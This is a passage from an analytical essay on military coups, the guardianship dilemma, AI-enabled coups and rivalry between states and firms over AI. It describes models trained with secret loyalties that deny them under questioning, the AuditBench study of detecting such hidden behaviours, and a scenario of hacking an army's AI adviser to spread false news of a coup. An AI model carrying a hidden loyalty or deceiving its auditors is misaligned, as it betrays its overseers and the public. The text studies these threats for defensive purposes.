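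Suppose an officer in a coup will keep his career if he backs the winner and go to prison if he backs the loser. He has reason to join the plotters as soon as he thinks they will probably win, even if he dislikes them. In an army of 100 battalions whose commanders all think this way, five battalions can take the country by convincing the other 95 that most of the army has already changed sides.

This is why plotters seize radio stations. According to Singh, they should use the airtime to announce that they have won rather than to explain why they deserve to. Generals succeed more often than junior officers, partly because they can control what other officers hear. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes a tactic from Singh's book in which the plotters call the army's leaders to a meeting, announce that everyone present supports the coup, and wait to see whether anybody objects.

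The stronger side in a coup can lose if people believe its soldiers are deserting. In August 1991, hardliners attempting a coup in Moscow had far more troops than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who opposed them. But Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters called off their attack on parliament because they doubted that their troops would obey.

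Orbach (2017) accepts most of Singh's theory in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* but thinks it neglects ideology and civilians. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and the data leave out earlier coups such as Kapp's. In Japan in 1936, a revolt by junior officers seemed to be gaining support until the emperor, whom the rebels considered divine, ordered the army to crush it. In Turkey in 2016, plotters captured a television station and declared themselves in charge. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan answered through a mobile phone that a presenter on another channel held up to the camera, and crowds surrounded the tanks.

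AI could make it easier to mislead officers. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of an army relies on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it so that it tells every officer at once that the coup has already succeeded. They would need to control that one system for a few hours. Whether they would need a lead in AI to do this depends on how well the army protects the adviser.

Forged videos are an easier option, but officers who expect forgeries may also distrust real videos. In January 2019, Gabon's government released a video of a speech by President Ali Bongo, who had been ill abroad for months. Some of his opponents called it an AI forgery. Soldiers then seized the national radio station, citing the speech as a sign that Bongo was unfit to rule. Loyal forces defeated them within hours. Later technical checks found no clear evidence of forgery.

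If officers trust nothing they see on a screen, many will wait. That helps whichever side already holds the palace and the airport.

### The guardianship dilemma

An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove that ruler. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. A ruler can keep the army weak, but then has less protection against invaders and rebels.

McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that the usual version of the dilemma leaves out the enemies a general inherits from the ruler by seizing power. A serious threat from outside can therefore keep the general loyal.

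In their model, the general's army has a strength of A, the ruler's own guard has G, and the outside threat has T. Ruling the country is worth 1 to the general, and defeat is worth 0. Serving the present ruler is worth b, and attempting a coup costs c. If the general's skill is left out for simplicity:

value of loyalty = b × A / (A + T)

value of a coup = A / (A + G) × A / (A + T) − c

A loyal general has to defeat only the outside threat, while a disloyal one has to defeat the guard as well. McMahon and Slantchev keep the guard's strength fixed and do not discuss AI, but the same equations can show what happens if AI strengthens only some of the three forces. In this example, b is 0.5 and c is 0.1.

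| Army | Ruler's guard | Outside threat | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup | Better choice for the general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.46 | Coup |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.15 | Loyalty |
| 12 | 1 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.52 | Coup |
| 12 | 1 | 24 | 0.17 | 0.21 | Coup |
| 12 | 4 | 24 | 0.17 | 0.15 | Loyalty |

When the threat rises from 1 to 6, the general stays loyal. If AI then makes the army four times as strong, a coup becomes the better choice again. This holds even if the foreign enemy also becomes four times as strong, because the ruler's guard has fallen behind. The general is loyal again once the guard has upgraded too. A ruler who buys AI for the army to keep up with a foreign rival therefore has to strengthen the palace guard at the same rate.

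A ruler who knows how serious the threat is can always choose an army size that ensures loyalty, according to McMahon and Slantchev. The risk of a coup arises when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who overestimates the threat builds too large an army, and a general who knows the enemy is weak can then safely take power. AI could reduce this risk if it gave the ruler an independent analysis of the intelligence, or increase it if the army owned the only system that could analyze the intelligence.

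Rulers can also keep generals loyal by sharing power with them. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, argue that governments founded by rebels last unusually long because their leaders share power with the commanders who fought beside them. Forethought points out that a leader with loyal machines could later replace even close allies. Commanders who foresee this have good reason to block machines that obey only the ruler, and they may be able to do so while the army still consists mostly of people.

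A ruler can also build a second force to balance the army. Carey, Colaresi and Mitchell (2016), in *Risk Mitigation, Regime Security, and Militias*, argue that governments form armed groups outside the regular forces partly to reduce the risk of a coup. But the second force may also become a threat to the ruler.

### Sudan's two armies

Omar al-Bashir, who took power in Sudan in a coup in 1989, turned militias from the war in Darfur into the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) in 2013, partly as a counterweight to the army. In April 2019, during mass protests, the army and the RSF removed him together. They cooperated again in a coup against the civilian-led government in October 2021, then went to war with each other in April 2023.

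Sudan's army began the war with an air force, and the RSF with fast-moving fighters who soon held most of the capital, Khartoum. Iranian Mohajer-6 drones helped the army retake part of neighbouring Omdurman in early 2024, and the army later bought Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones. The RSF obtained long-range Chinese-made drones. UN investigators and others have accused the United Arab Emirates of arming the RSF, which the Emirates deny. In May 2025, drones struck Port Sudan, the army's wartime seat of government, hundreds of kilometres from the front. The army blamed the RSF for the attack.

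Neither side had the world's best drones, and a force with better ones could have beaten either. But each side needed to match the other, so neither could stop upgrading. Neither could make such equipment in large numbers, so both depended on foreign suppliers.

Both sides still needed soldiers to hold the territory they won, and drones alone did not decide the war. The army retook Khartoum in March 2025 after months of fighting on the ground, and the RSF captured the city of El Fasher that October after a siege of about 18 months.

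### Takeover by a sitting leader

A coup is an illegal seizure of the state by a small group, such as officers, often within hours. In an executive takeover, a sitting leader removes the limits on their own power step by step, often over years. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which had been a democracy for decades before the government filled the courts and other bodies with loyalists until little was left to restrain it.

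Coups and struggles between factions can overlap. In July 2021, Tunisia's elected president, Kais Saied, dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament, and soldiers blocked the building's gates. Saied already held office, but he needed the army's help on the first day. He then ruled by decree and introduced a new constitution a year later.

The judges, members of parliament, party rivals and journalists who oppose a sitting leader may be able to buy the same AI models, but they don't have the leader's legal powers or access to tax records and police files. Forethought notes that governments often leave some of their powers unused because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could have every opposition donor audited while leaving supporters alone. This would require only AI that can read accounts and officials willing to sign the audit letters.

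Governments have also used surveillance on other members of the political elite. In September 2021, Nikos Androulakis, who was running to lead the Greek opposition party PASOK, received a text message with a link that would have installed the spyware Predator on his phone. He did not open the link, but Greece's intelligence service had begun tapping his phone that month, with a prosecutor's approval, and listened until shortly after he won the leadership in December.

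The Greek data protection authority later identified 87 people who had received messages with Predator links. According to Greek press reports, they included government ministers and senior officers. The head of the intelligence service and the prime minister's closest aide resigned in August 2022. The government denies having bought or used Predator, and in 2024 a Supreme Court prosecutor found no evidence that any state agency had done so.

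In Poland the government's role is clearer. In 2017 its anti-corruption bureau bought Pegasus, Israeli spyware that can infect a phone without the owner doing anything. The bureau paid 25 million zlotys, about $7 million, from a fund for crime victims. The University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that somebody had hacked Senator Krzysztof Brejza's phone 33 times in 2019, while he was running the opposition's election campaign. State television broadcast doctored versions of his messages. The next government's prosecutor general reported in 2024 that 578 people had been targets between 2017 and 2022, and Polish media named politicians from the former ruling party among them.

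Spyware depends on flaws that Apple and Google have not yet fixed, so its makers have to stay ahead of both companies. Poland licensed spyware from an Israeli firm and reportedly lost the licence in 2021. A faction can therefore gain a temporary advantage over its rivals without being able to build the spyware itself, as long as its supplier is willing and its rivals don't have the same supplier.

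These advantages did not decide who governed. Poland's ruling party won the 2019 election but lost power after the next one in 2023, and Androulakis still leads PASOK in Greece. In both countries, courts, newspapers and elections could limit the use of secret information. In Turkey, they had already lost much of that ability after the failed coup of 2016, when the government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees. Turkish prosecutors treated use of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app, as evidence of belonging to the movement they blamed for the coup. In 2017 they admitted that more than 11,000 people on their lists had connected to ByLock without knowing it.

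### Machines that openly obey one leader

Forethought's April 2025 report names three dangers: openly loyal machines, secret loyalties and exclusive access to the best AI. All three would require systems much better than those available when the report came out.

A leader who wants machines that openly obey one person needs the authority to deploy them, but doesn't need better AI than other countries have. In a scenario that Davidson described to Filan, tension with China pushes the United States to deploy military robots quickly, and the president insists that they follow the commander-in-chief. Opponents see the danger but lose the political argument. The president doesn't need a brilliant AI strategist, because the plan is obvious. Even if opponents have equally good AI, they can't install it on robots that the government controls.

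The robots must be good enough to replace soldiers. A few battalions of them might be enough, if Singh's account also holds for machines. Davidson suggests that a leader could succeed with 10 per cent of the robots if the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Programming robots to stay out of politics may therefore help whoever controls the few that don't. Programming them to defend the constitution would avoid this, but somebody would have to decide in advance how a robot should recognise an attack on it.

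Forethought proposes dividing control instead, so that no one person commands enough robots for a coup. Different officers could each control a small group of robots, or orders to a large group could require several people's approval. Other proposals include buying from several suppliers, fitting an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement, and perhaps banning autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens. A determined leader might remove these safeguards, but the people protected by them would see it happen.

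The leader's advantage depends on keeping other insiders out. A general with strong hacking tools might take over the robots or switch them off, so the leader's security has to be better than the general's hacking.

### Machines with secret loyalties

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* says a model has a secret loyalty when someone has deliberately made it advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this. The model might wait for a trigger and carry out one planned action, or keep judging when and how to help that actor.

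In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI said the model had inferred by itself that it should follow its maker's views, and the company changed the model's instructions. If that explanation is right, Grok had no secret loyalty by this definition, because nobody had intended the behaviour. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that people can already train open-weight models to have secret loyalties that are not detected by tests based only on a model's answers.

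A head of state has little need for secrecy because they can openly demand machines that are loyal to them. The head of an AI company lacks that authority and would have to hide the loyalty from customers, employees and auditors. Forethought worries most about companies whose AI systems have replaced their engineers. A chief executive there could order those systems to build the loyalty into the next generation of models, and each generation could pass it on until it reached the army's AI systems.

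The plotter needs a lead over the auditors. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how well auditors can detect hidden behaviours. The researchers trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator then questioned each model using different sets of tools. Its success varied greatly with how the models had been trained. Models that had learned the behaviour from invented documents were easier to catch than those that had learned it from example conversations, and extra training against confessing made detection harder still.

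Researchers built these models as test cases, so the results are weak evidence of how well a company's executives could hide a loyalty if they knew the auditors' methods. Forethought recommends giving auditors a model's training data and the code that produced it, because hiding a loyalty may take special techniques that would be easier to spot there.

Several auditors are better than one only if they work differently. Suppose each of five auditors has a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden loyalty. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five miss it is about 17 per cent. If they all use the same method and miss the same things, that chance could be close to 70 per cent.

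A plotter also has to stay ahead from the day the company trains the model until the coup, because, as Davidson points out, somebody could test a stored copy years later with a method that did not exist at the time of training. Davidson also expects drones and robots to run on hundreds of different AI systems, and even a company whose AI had designed them all might find it very hard to keep control of every one. For both reasons, a company's leaders could find a coup much harder than a president would, even with better AI.

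### Exclusive access

Exclusive access needs the largest lead, because it helps a plotter only if nobody able to resist has similar AI. Forethought expects exclusive access to become more likely as training costs rise and fewer companies can afford to compete. Access could also narrow inside a company. Employees now use new models before the public does, but if AI replaced them, only a few executives might know what the newest system could do.

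With such a system, a plotter might hack the army's robots, design weapons in secret or plan a political campaign better than any opponent. Forethought argues that if everyone had these capabilities, "different actors could keep each other in check". To illustrate this using the ratio formula with m = 2, suppose AI gives a president a strength of 16, while parliament, the courts and the army have 4 each. If all three resist together, the president has a 64 per cent chance of winning. If the same AI raises each of them to 16, the chance falls to 10 per cent. It would still be 50 per cent against any one of them acting alone, so the president's opponents have to coordinate, as officers do in Singh's account.

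Sharing a model may not be enough to share its power. Forethought notes that a small group could keep its advantage by controlling the chips needed to run the model at its best. Parliament could also have an excellent AI adviser but no military drones of its own.

Sharing AI capabilities is also risky, since they could help terrorists or a hostile state. Forethought therefore proposes sharing AI for strategy and general office work widely, giving hacking tools first to those who protect important systems, and having several government bodies oversee weapons research without making it public. This seems sensible for a country with independent institutions, but a ruler who already controls those institutions could share the AI with all of them and still face no check.

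Davidson is less sure that exclusive access would be enough for a coup without loyal machines in service. He thinks the most obvious use for that access is to get such machines deployed, for example by working out how to win the political argument for them. Otherwise the plotter might need AI far beyond human ability and secret factories to build an army. A modest lead in strategy would help a leader who already controlled the state much more than it would help an outsider.

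### Whether coups with AI would come first in weak states

Some people expect AI-enabled coups to happen first in countries that use frontier AI but don't develop it. These countries often have weaker courts and parliaments, so fewer people can stop a plot, and developers' rules may protect their citizens less. A foreign company or government might also help a local faction take power in return for minerals or political support. The United Fruit Company similarly lobbied for the American-backed coup in Guatemala in 1954. On this view, plotters would test their methods in poorer countries before anyone used them in richer ones.

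Coups have been common in poorer regions. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Singh found that 80 per cent of countries in sub-Saharan Africa, 67 per cent in Latin America and 50 per cent in Asia had at least one coup attempt between 1950 and 2000. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* reports that rising poverty and military spending are associated with a higher risk of coups in governments that mix democracy and autocracy.

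But this history also weakens the argument. Since 2020, soldiers have seized power in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon without advanced AI. AI adds little to a plotter's chances where a few hundred soldiers can take the presidential palace. Poor countries are also unlikely to be among the first with robot armies.

Forethought stresses the danger in countries that lead in AI. Davidson and colleagues argue that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the United States, or whichever country has the best AI. Davidson also told Filan that autocracies such as China and Russia face a very large risk of executive takeover, because their leaders have already removed most limits on their power. He thought that refusing to sell them AI might only delay such takeovers, since China would eventually develop its own and could sell it to other autocracies.

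The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of coup. A coup in a leading AI country could do the most harm, but it requires either machines that can replace soldiers or a very large lead in AI. In a poorer country, AI may matter more after the coup than during it. Davidson recalls that Ghana's soldiers once handed power back to civilians because so much of society refused to cooperate. Soldiers who take power with rifles today could use open-weight models to monitor officials who stall, and wait a few years for AI that can do those officials' jobs.

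## Rivalry between states and between firms

A government that uses last year's open-weight models to control its officials may still lose a war to a neighbour that has this year's. The neighbour keeps getting better models while the officials do not, so the government has to keep improving its own just to keep up.

### Where being ahead counts

In hacking, a slightly better AI can be enough to break in. Suppose two states use AI to search the same software for flaws. If the defender's AI finds everything the attacker's AI can find, and engineers fix it all in time, the attacker can't get in that way. But the attacker may get in if its AI finds even one flaw that the defender's AI missed, however good the defender's AI was by last year's standard.

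Having equal AI doesn't make the defender safe either, because fixes take time to reach every computer. But defenders see their own code first, and a program has a limited number of flaws, so a state might eventually fix a small system so thoroughly that even a better AI finds nothing. That would be much harder with an army's whole network, which changes every week.

The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), suggests that hacking could discourage war. If each side suspects that the other has broken into its networks, neither can be sure that its missiles and radios will work in a war. But a state that could remove the enemy's hackers from its own networks while disabling the enemy's communications would gain a large advantage, at least for a while.

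Speed in targeting works similarly. Suppose a gun crew needs four minutes to fire and drive away, and the enemy needs six minutes to spot the gun and hit it. The crew usually survives. If AI cuts the enemy's time to three minutes, the crew usually dies, unless it learns to fire and leave in two. A gain of only three minutes reverses the outcome because it makes the enemy faster than the crew.

*AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, describes a similar jump in military planning. Some moves look attractive at first and turn out badly only several steps later, such as an advance that leaves an army short of fuel. If one side's AI can reliably look ten steps ahead and the other's only six, the first side can set traps that take eight steps to close. A small lead in planning depth could matter very little until the leading side can look far enough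 ahead to set a common kind of trap that the other side can't foresee.

Military research may offer the largest advantage. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made as much progress as it would in a century at the old rate. The last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, which are meant to stay hidden for decades, would not yet have gone on its first deployment.

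A lead in AI becomes a lead in weapons only after people have built the weapons and learned to use them. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that the military's ability to absorb AI would matter more than the technology. Fearon makes the same point about drone swarms, which need factories, suppliers and thousands of small decisions however well an AI designs them. He also expects better targeting to favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground.

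### Decisive strategic advantage

Some people think a lead in AI could settle the rivalry for good. The idea of a decisive strategic advantage comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in 2014 as one large enough to allow complete world domination. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every kind of thinking, would give its first owner such an advantage.

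Aschenbrenner's main comparison was the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition defeated one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner attributed the lopsided result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, and argued that superintelligence could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years might then be as decisive as the coalition's.

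If research really runs ten times faster, a lead of two to three years would be worth 20 to 30 years of research at the usual pace. But open-weight models trail the leading models by three to eight months, which would be worth only about two and a half to seven years. For a three-month lead to be worth 25 years, military research would have to run 100 times faster than usual.

Aschenbrenner's conclusion depends on several premises, and they don't all need the same lead:

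| Premise | Lead it needs |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research so much that followers can't keep up | Months, if the speed-up is abrupt |
| AI speeds up weapons research | Two to three years at ten times the usual speed |
| The leader builds the weapons and learns to use them | Probably years, except for hacking |
| The weapons can disarm a nuclear-armed rival | Unknown, and perhaps no lead is enough |
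| Rivals don't steal the AI or sabotage it | Longer than rivals need to notice and act |

People disagree most about the first premise. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that the United States and China may be only months apart. They argue that a country could still leap ahead if AI did all of its AI research without people, and that, by most forecasts, this process would produce superintelligence in months to years.

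Even so, a follower who starts the same process four months later and moves at the same speed finishes four months later, so the leader would have superintelligence to itself for only four months. In that time it would have to win or stop the follower from finishing. A longer lead would give it time to build weapons, but with a short one it would probably have to rely on hacking, which needs no new factories. Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead of mere months matters relies heavily on hacking.

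The lead also shrinks if the follower steals the leader's model. Aschenbrenner thought this was a serious danger because he believed American companies' security was so poor that China could easily steal their methods.

Whoever is ahead must also be willing to use the advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to subdue the Soviet Union. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders doubted that the public would accept an unprovoked attack. Leaders might hesitate less to use AI weapons that killed fewer people.

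### Nuclear weapons as a threshold

A state that can absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy some of the attacker's cities has a secure second strike. It doesn't need as many warheads as its enemy, or as large an economy. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny fraction of its warheads, but Fearon argues that its nuclear force makes it quite safe from invasion.

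Fearon compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which strength and skill decide the winner. A crisis between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more. Kim Jong Un presumably cares more about staying in power than any American president cares about removing him. Nuclear weapons give weaker protection to things that matter less to the state that owns them, such as a disputed island.

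AI could remove this protection by helping an attacker destroy all the weapons at once, cut the links between leaders and their forces, or shoot down whatever the victim launched. Destroying all the weapons at once requires extraordinary reliability. If a state has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all ten is only about 60 per cent. At 99 per cent for each submarine, it rises to about 90 per cent. Each submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be a catastrophe.

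Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the cost of destroying nuclear forces has protected them more than physical limits have. An attacker would need radar satellites to spot submarine wakes and moving missile launchers, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop the missiles that survived. If an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile costs $1 million, the defender can afford to build more missiles than the attacker can stop. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the leading state's costs tenfold or more. If its interceptors cost $100,000 and the lagging state's missiles still cost $1 million, building more missiles would no longer protect the lagging state.

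Pimpale's evidence supports a smaller saving. Research and administration make up roughly half to 70 per cent of spending at two American rocket companies. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall two- to threefold. A tenfold fall would also require much cheaper production and parts. Pimpale expects savings on these too, partly because design and testing account for most of the price of many components.

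Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, made the opposing case on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They argued that submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar, the ocean is full of noise, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other. A state can also protect its submarines and launchers cheaply by playing recordings of submarines through underwater speakers, hanging netting over roads, building dummy launchers and driving the real ones faster.

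Fearon adds that a commander can choose a route by tossing a coin in private, and an AI with no information about the toss can't predict the result. A state that feared missile defences could also send its bombs by other means, such as smuggling them into enemy cities in advance. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently partly because it worried about American missile defence.

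The attacker can't test any of this against the real target. A president would have to launch hundreds of warheads relying on an AI system that had never done the job. This is the best argument against a disarming strike, and it holds even if satellites get cheaper.

A lead could still create a period of danger. Winter-Levy thinks this depends on whether AI improves faster than threatened states can adapt. Thousands of new satellites would be easy to see, giving a rival years to respond, but AI that got more out of the intelligence a government already collects would be much harder to notice.

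The threshold is also lower for some nuclear states than for others. Britain has four nuclear-armed submarines and normally keeps one on patrol, so an attacker would only have to find that one and hit the rest in port. Russia has submarines, silos, bombers and mobile launchers. A large lead in AI would therefore threaten a small nuclear force first. Lagging states can make their forces harder to destroy by hiding more weapons, but they may also launch at the first warning, which makes an accidental war more likely.

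Only nine states have nuclear weapons. The rest must rely on allies, on defences strong enough to deter an invasion, or on having nothing that a stronger state wants badly.

### Stronger armies that lost

Even without nuclear weapons, a weaker side sometimes outlasts a stronger one. Winter-Levy points out that the United States lost in Vietnam and to the Taliban in Afghanistan despite having far better technology than its opponents. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied wars since 1800 in which one side was at least five times as strong, measured by population and armed forces. The weaker side won about 30 per cent of them, and more than half of those after 1950.

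The weaker side in such a war can usually win without defeating the enemy's army if it keeps fighting until the enemy's losses outweigh what the enemy stands to gain. North Vietnam's leaders had more at stake than American voters because they were fighting for their own country. The voters had to decide whether to keep sending their sons to a foreign war, in which about 58,000 Americans died.

Robots could weaken this form of resistance, because a government that loses machines instead of soldiers may be willing to fight longer. But a foreign power also has to find people who will govern for it. Much of the Afghan army stopped fighting within weeks in August 2021 as American forces left, although it had better equipment than the Taliban. Until machines can police a city and run its offices, an occupier will need local soldiers and officials, and they can refuse to cooperate.

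### Inventing AI and using it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that rank in invention is the wrong thing to measure over the long run. His *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) covers general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which many industries can use. They raise a country's output only after spreading through its whole economy, which takes decades. The country that gains most is therefore the one that trains many ordinary engineers to use the technology, even if another country invented it.

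In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the best chemists, but the United States became the richest industrial power by spreading machine tools and standard parts through its factories. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. Ding argues that the United States stayed ahead because computers spread more widely through its economy than through Japan's.

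Suppose one country takes ten years to bring AI into most of its offices and factories, and another takes 15. A six-month lead in building models would matter much less than the five-year lead in adoption. Being ahead in adoption would still matter, because the slower country would be poorer than the faster one. A government that wants power abroad would need to be ahead in using AI, but it might do this with models that others invented.

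Ding's cases might be a poor guide if AI can do the work needed to adopt it, such as rewriting old software and training staff. They also concern economic power over decades, whereas an army that will face better drones next spring can't wait for its country's engineering colleges to improve.

### When an economic lead grows

Earlier technological leads mostly faded as others copied the technology. Tobias Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models when a lead in AI would grow instead. In the model, a leading economy and a follower compete in a world where AI can do any work that people can. The model tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, in how widely they use AI, and in the chips and data centres available to run it. A fourth gap, in other capital such as buildings and machinery, also affects income.

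Once the leader's initial head start has ended, the three main equations are:

change in quality gap = a × quality gap + b × use gap

change in use gap = c × quality gap + d × use gap − a penalty if chips run short

change in hardware gap = e × income gap + f × hardware gap

If a is negative, the follower copies the leader and the quality gap shrinks. At −0.14, the gap would halve every five years if nothing else happened. If a is positive, better AI speeds up AI research and the gap widens by itself.

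The lead can also grow when a is negative, because wider use of AI produces experience that improves it (b), and better AI encourages wider use (c). When chips are plentiful, the lead grows if b × c is greater than a × d. For example, if a and d are both −0.2, a × d is 0.04. If b and c are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows. When chips are scarce, a leader can similarly extend its lead by spending its extra income on more of them.

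Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen numbers, giving the leader a head start of between three months and two years. In about half the runs, the leader's income per person reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The table shows how this share differs depending on whether investment moves quickly or slowly to where AI makes it productive.

| Head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
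|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

A head start eight times as long raised the share by only 16 to 20 percentage points. The gap eventually closed in about a fifth of runs, however long the head start. The feedback between AI, use and investment determined whether the economies drew apart, and the length of the head start mainly affected how fast they did so.

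The figure of about half is not a forecast, because it depends heavily on how likely one thinks self-improving AI is, much as Aschenbrenner's result does. Sytsma drew a evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so roughly five runs in eight assumed that better AI speeds up its own improvement. These runs made up 96 per cent of those that reached the hundredfold gap. Of the 1,500 or so runs without that assumption, only 82, or about 5 per cent, reached it.

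Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower tries to slow the leader once the leader's income is five times the follower's. The strongest measures, which hit the leader's AI research and its supply of chips together, prevented the hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of runs without self-improving AI, but in only 12 per cent of runs with it. Weaker measures taken earlier generally did better than strong ones taken late, according to *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Geopolitics of AGI's plain summary of the work.

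The model covers income and leaves out allies and armies. South Koreans are already about 30 times as rich as North Koreans, and the South still can't safely invade the North. A hundredfold income gap would let the leader outspend the follower on almost everything, but whether it could dominate the follower would depend on the follower's nuclear weapons and on how long the follower had to prepare.

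### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

A state that expects to lose the race may try to stop it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using that threat as a deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that saw a rival trying to gain dominance through AI would respond with covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and as a last resort physical attacks on data centres. They argue that if both sides expected this response, neither would try to gain dominance.

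A state doesn't need the better AI to sabotage a rival's. Large data centres give off a lot of heat, are hard to put underground and depend on fragile supply chains, and an ordinary missile can destroy one. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a lagging state could therefore cancel a rival's lead once it had enough capability to sabotage it, much as nuclear weapons let a state with a small army deter one with a large army.

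The saboteur has to know when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest acting when a huge number of AIs are designing the next generation without people. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that rivals may not be able to tell when this is happening. David Abecassis thinks the process could take days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it taking months or years, and that inspections could reveal earlier warning signs.

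Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged. If sabotage works 70 per cent of the time, a state that carries on has a 30 per cent chance of success instead of none. The threat works only if sabotage leaves a state much worse off than stopping would, for example because it destroys expensive data centres or could start a war.

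Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a determined rival, because the rival has to spend money on protection that would otherwise go into research. They add that MAIM doesn't rely on punishment, so it doesn't matter if the victim can't tell who attacked. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States and China both do, so an attack on either one's data centres would raise the stakes of the conflict, like a bid in Fearon's auction.

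MAIM works only if security falls within a narrow range. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that security must be strong enough to keep terrorists and other groups from stealing the AI, but weak enough that rival governments can see each other's progress and interfere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, rival governments could threaten them only with missiles.

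The lagging state's incentive to attack also depends on how suddenly AI becomes useful. If the benefits come gradually, Pruet and colleagues reason, the state loses little by waiting and a lot by attacking. If a single advance could bring decisive superiority, an attack may look safer than waiting. MAIM would be least stable when a small lead mattered most.

Some RAND researchers would rather reduce what a state loses by coming second. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, recommend making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive attacks. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint along with resilience. These measures would reduce the panic that makes a first strike tempting, though they would help less if the winner could disarm everyone else.

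### Whether second place pays for AI companies

Companies can usually survive without destroying their competitors. Amazon has the largest share of the cloud computing market, but Microsoft and Google also earn billions from it. In web search, by contrast, Google has about nine-tenths of the market and the runner-up has very little. The AI market would be like web search if the leader's users gave it data that made its models steadily better than everyone else's.

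Firms at or near the front of AI development take in a lot of money but do not necessarily make a profit. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each took in billions of dollars but spent more than they earned.

Falling prices make it hard to recover that spending. If a new model costs $3 billion to develop and a competitor matches it after three months, the company has to earn $1 billion a month above its running costs during those months, while it can still charge more. If the competitor takes six months, $500 million a month is enough. A company that trains its model on the leader's outputs spends far less on development, so it can make money at prices too low for the leader to recover its costs.

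Customers don't switch AI suppliers right away, which gives companies time to recover from a bad year. In mid-2025 Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, reported that only 11 per cent of the businesses it surveyed had switched in the past year, while two-thirds had moved to a newer model from the same supplier.

Many customers don't need the best model. In October 2025 Brian Chesky, the chief executive of the home-rental company Airbnb, said the company's customer-service software relied heavily on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, because it was good, fast and cheap. Airbnb also used OpenAI's newest models, but less, because others were faster and cheaper.

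A company that uses AI to answer customers' questions, like a ministry that uses it to sort petitions, doesn't need the best model. Once a model is good enough, price matters more. A bank defending itself against hackers, or a trading firm competing with other firms, has more reason to pay for the best. The leading AI companies may therefore keep their most valuable customers while losing much of the ordinary work to cheaper models.

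RAND suggests that if AI causes serious accidents, firms or countries that fell behind early could later overtake the leaders because they had managed the risks better.

### When a company's lead matters against a state

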